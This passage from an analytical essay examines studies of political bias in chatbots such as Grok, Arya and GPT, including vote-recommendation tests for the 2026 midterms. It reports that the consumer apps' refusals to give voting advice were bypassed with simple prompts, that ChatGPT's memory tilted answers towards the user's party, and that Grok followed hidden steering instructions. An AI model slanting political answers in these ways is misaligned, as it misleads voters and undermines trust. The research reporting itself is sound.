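| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite presents this as a left lean in every chatbot, while The Decoder treats Gemini as an exception. Both count Grok among the left-leaning models, but on weak evidence. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 30, so Grok apparently gave 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments, 10 with only right-leaning ones and 8 with both. A fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10 about 83% of the time.

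A single question can change a gap this small. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. If the reporter scored opposition to conquest as left-leaning, that question alone added one to the left-leaning count of each of the other five models, though many conservatives would also oppose such a war. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model that leaves them out may be accurate rather than biased.

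Grok gave one-sided answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions, but its left-leaning and right-leaning answers came close to cancelling out. On transgender rights, it gave only the right-leaning position, which is also Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI intervened on that topic. Gemini also scored near the middle, but it did so by presenting both sides almost every time. An average would put the two models close together, even though a user who asked about a single subject would usually get one side from Grok and both sides from Gemini.

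Whether Grok's result counts as a failed correction depends on the goal. Musk promised political neutrality, and a near-even split is close to neutral on average. But it is far from what a conservative chatbot would produce, and it doesn't amount to treating both sides fairly in each answer.

Arya is a better example for the resistance argument. Gab says it built the model with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet on this test Arya gave about 15 answers with only left-leaning arguments and one with only right-leaning arguments. (The Decoder puts the ratio at twelve to one.) A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Some of it may come from the values Gab chose, since a Christian can oppose executions out of mercy or support welfare out of charity, but that could hardly explain all of it.

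Arya's score doesn't show how hard Gab tried to make it conservative. A company could market a model as conservative after training it on millions of words of conservative writing, or after adding a paragraph of instructions to another company's model. If Gab did that much training, Arya is strong evidence that a left lean is hard to train away. If Gab only added instructions, Arya mostly shows that a prompt about values has a weak effect on short answers about policy. Because the fine-tuning experiments needed so few examples, it is at least as plausible that Gab made little effort as that the model was hard to change.

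### An election study with the opposite result

Four months later, Grok appeared firmly Republican. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor in the 2026 midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. They agreed in fewer than 10% of races, which the first two figures nearly guarantee.

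Parikh's team used the companies' APIs and ended the prompt with, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Both models could search the web, and they differed in what they searched for as well as in their sources. Grok looked more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and ChatGPT for those on healthcare and abortion. ChatGPT also searched more for the Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their opponents, while Grok was more likely to look up both.

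Grok cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but it also cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of Turning Point Action (a conservative campaign group) in 23%, and X in 41%. ChatGPT drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The last three have content partnerships with OpenAI, which may have influenced the sources ChatGPT used.

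At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with search switched off and the candidates' names supplied.

| Model, without search | Democrat | Republican | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

GPT's preference hardly changed. Of the 25 candidates it picked, 24 were Democrats. Grok's preference for Republicans vanished. Parikh concluded that GPT had mostly decided already, "it's in the weights", while Grok's result came from its search terms and sources. (Weights are the model's parameters.)

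The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, although 30 races are a small sample. The conclusion about Grok needs more care, because something has to determine what Grok searches for. xAI may have trained the model to look up taxes and crime before abortion, in which case the lean is in the weights after all and shows only when the model can search. The preference may instead come from instructions. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every API request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, enough to hold several paragraphs about how to search and which sources to trust.

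Grok's 27 refusals do not show that its underlying politics are neutral, either. A developer might train a model not to recommend candidates unless it can check current information, and that model would refuse regardless of its politics. The three Democrats Grok chose are too few to suggest a hidden left lean.

Parikh could test whether the sources or the models explain the difference by giving both models the same fixed set of documents about each race. If Grok still chose Republicans and GPT still chose Democrats, the difference would come from how the models weigh evidence. If their choices converged, the original difference would have come from the sources they found.

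A study of Japan's February 2026 election suggests that a model's sources can strongly affect which party it recommends. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models 36,300 requests for voting guidance from invented voters, varying their sex, region and policy views. Two of the models were versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that could search only the web and one that could also search X. When the voters held left-leaning views, all five models, including the Grok version with access to X, recommended the Japanese Communist Party from the eleven parties on the ballot. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could access.

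### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. Parikh had used a developer interface and demanded a recommendation, whereas most people use the consumer app, which declines to tell them how to vote. In Convovo's first test, the consumer versions of both ChatGPT and Grok declined. Parikh answered that simple prompts got around these safeguards and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier findings.

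A Princeton audit supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT rarely makes voting recommendations. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked election questions from their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November, twice with the app's memory on and twice with it off. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, 2 contained an outright recommendation.

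The same audit found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, mostly through what the answers emphasized. The result is preliminary and the effect is small. It appeared for both Democrats and Republicans, so it is not evidence either way on whether ChatGPT's answers lean left on average. But it shows that an app can slant its answers without naming a candidate, which was Parikh's larger worry. For example, people who ask which issues matter most in a race may get a list that favours one party.

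The objection matters less for the dispute about training than it does for voters. The API lacks some of the app's instructions and safeguards, so it is closer to the model itself, and OpenAI's training has left in place any lean that appears there. The app's refusals would show only that OpenAI can stop the lean from appearing in one kind of answer.

### How Grok can lean left in June and Republican in October

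The Post and Convovo tests measured different things in different versions of Grok, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. xAI moved from Grok 4.3 to 4.7 between the two tests and may have changed the training, the prompt or the search tool.

Forcing a model to choose would also exaggerate a small preference. Suppose a model rates the Republican one point above the Democrat on a hundred-point scale in 92 races out of 100. It would name the Republican in all 92 if it had to pick one, even though it would describe the candidates as nearly equal if asked to discuss them. The Post allowed answers that presented both sides, and Grok gave them 27% of the time, but Convovo's prompt didn't allow them.

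Another difference is that the Post asked about one policy at a time, while a vote for a candidate covers all of them at once. The recommendation therefore depends on which policies the model considers. A model that gives progressive answers on abortion and healthcare and conservative answers on taxes and immigration will probably recommend the Democrat if it looks up the first two and the Republican if it looks up the other two, even though its views on each policy stay the same. Grok looked up taxes and immigration. In the New York Times test, the questions on which xAI's prompts had moved Grok to the right were also about government and the economy.

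Parikh found that Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, such as accusations of sexual harassment or Nazi sympathies. This suggests that Grok's picks depended partly on information about the candidates beyond their party.

An earlier version of Grok had shown no strong preference when the prompt described the voter. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, Grok 4.1 Fast received descriptions of American voters, some close to the Democrats and some close to the Republicans. It recommended the Democrat 45.0% of the time and the Republican 48.3%, and refused the other 6.7% of the time. Convovo's prompt gave no such description, so Grok had to rely on its defaults or search results.

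### Resistance, half-hearted steering or borrowed answers

Arya and Grok's first two years offer some support for the view that the pretraining prior is hard to correct. As late as November 2025, PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) reported that Grok had recommended all the Democrats on a Virginia ballot. PJ Media is a conservative outlet that relied on screenshots and its own trial, and people tend to share screenshots that surprise them, but several users got the same result.

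Nobody outside xAI can say how hard the company tried to change Grok's political lean, which weakens this reading. The publicly known interventions were mostly lines in a prompt, and xAI withdrew or rewrote many of them, sometimes within a day. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* adds that other instructions had Grok present falling birth rates as the greatest threat to civilization and play down right-wing violence, and that later changes brought its answers closer to neutral. Editing a few sentences in a prompt and reversing the edits after a scandal doesn't test whether training can change a model's political lean. xAI may also have done serious political training with little effect, but the public record doesn't show it.

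Another explanation for Grok's left-leaning answers, from The Decoder, is that xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their output. Rozado had suggested the same of chatbots in general. This would explain why Grok answers like ChatGPT despite Musk's aims. It would also make the problem much easier to fix than the resistance argument implies, because xAI could filter or replace the other chatbots' output without changing the pretraining corpus. But this is still a guess, and it can't explain why a third of Grok's answers in the Post's test gave only right-leaning arguments, when GPT-5.5 gave only one such answer.

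Those answers and the Republican picks of October are the best evidence that Grok moved to the right. In 2024 it preferred the Democratic side on nearly every issue. By June 2026 it gave by far the most right-leaning answers of any model in the Post's test, and by October it recommended Republicans almost as regularly as GPT recommended Democrats. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but their results count against the claim that chatbots can't be moved to the right in practice.

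It is harder to tell whether xAI changed Grok's default answers or gave a similar model new instructions and sources. The run without search suggests the second, but the first is still possible because of the refusals and the hidden tokens. A better test would be to ask every version of Grok from 2023 onwards the same questions, with the same known prompt and no search, and then repeat them with the same documents supplied. xAI could do this in an afternoon if it has kept the old models.

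Even a complete set of old versions would be little help in judging whether corrections last. Grok's answers swung to the right and partly back during 2025, but the New York Times produced those swings by changing only the prompt. The swings therefore reflect xAI's changes of mind rather than a trained correction wearing off, though they resemble the instability that the resistance argument predicts.
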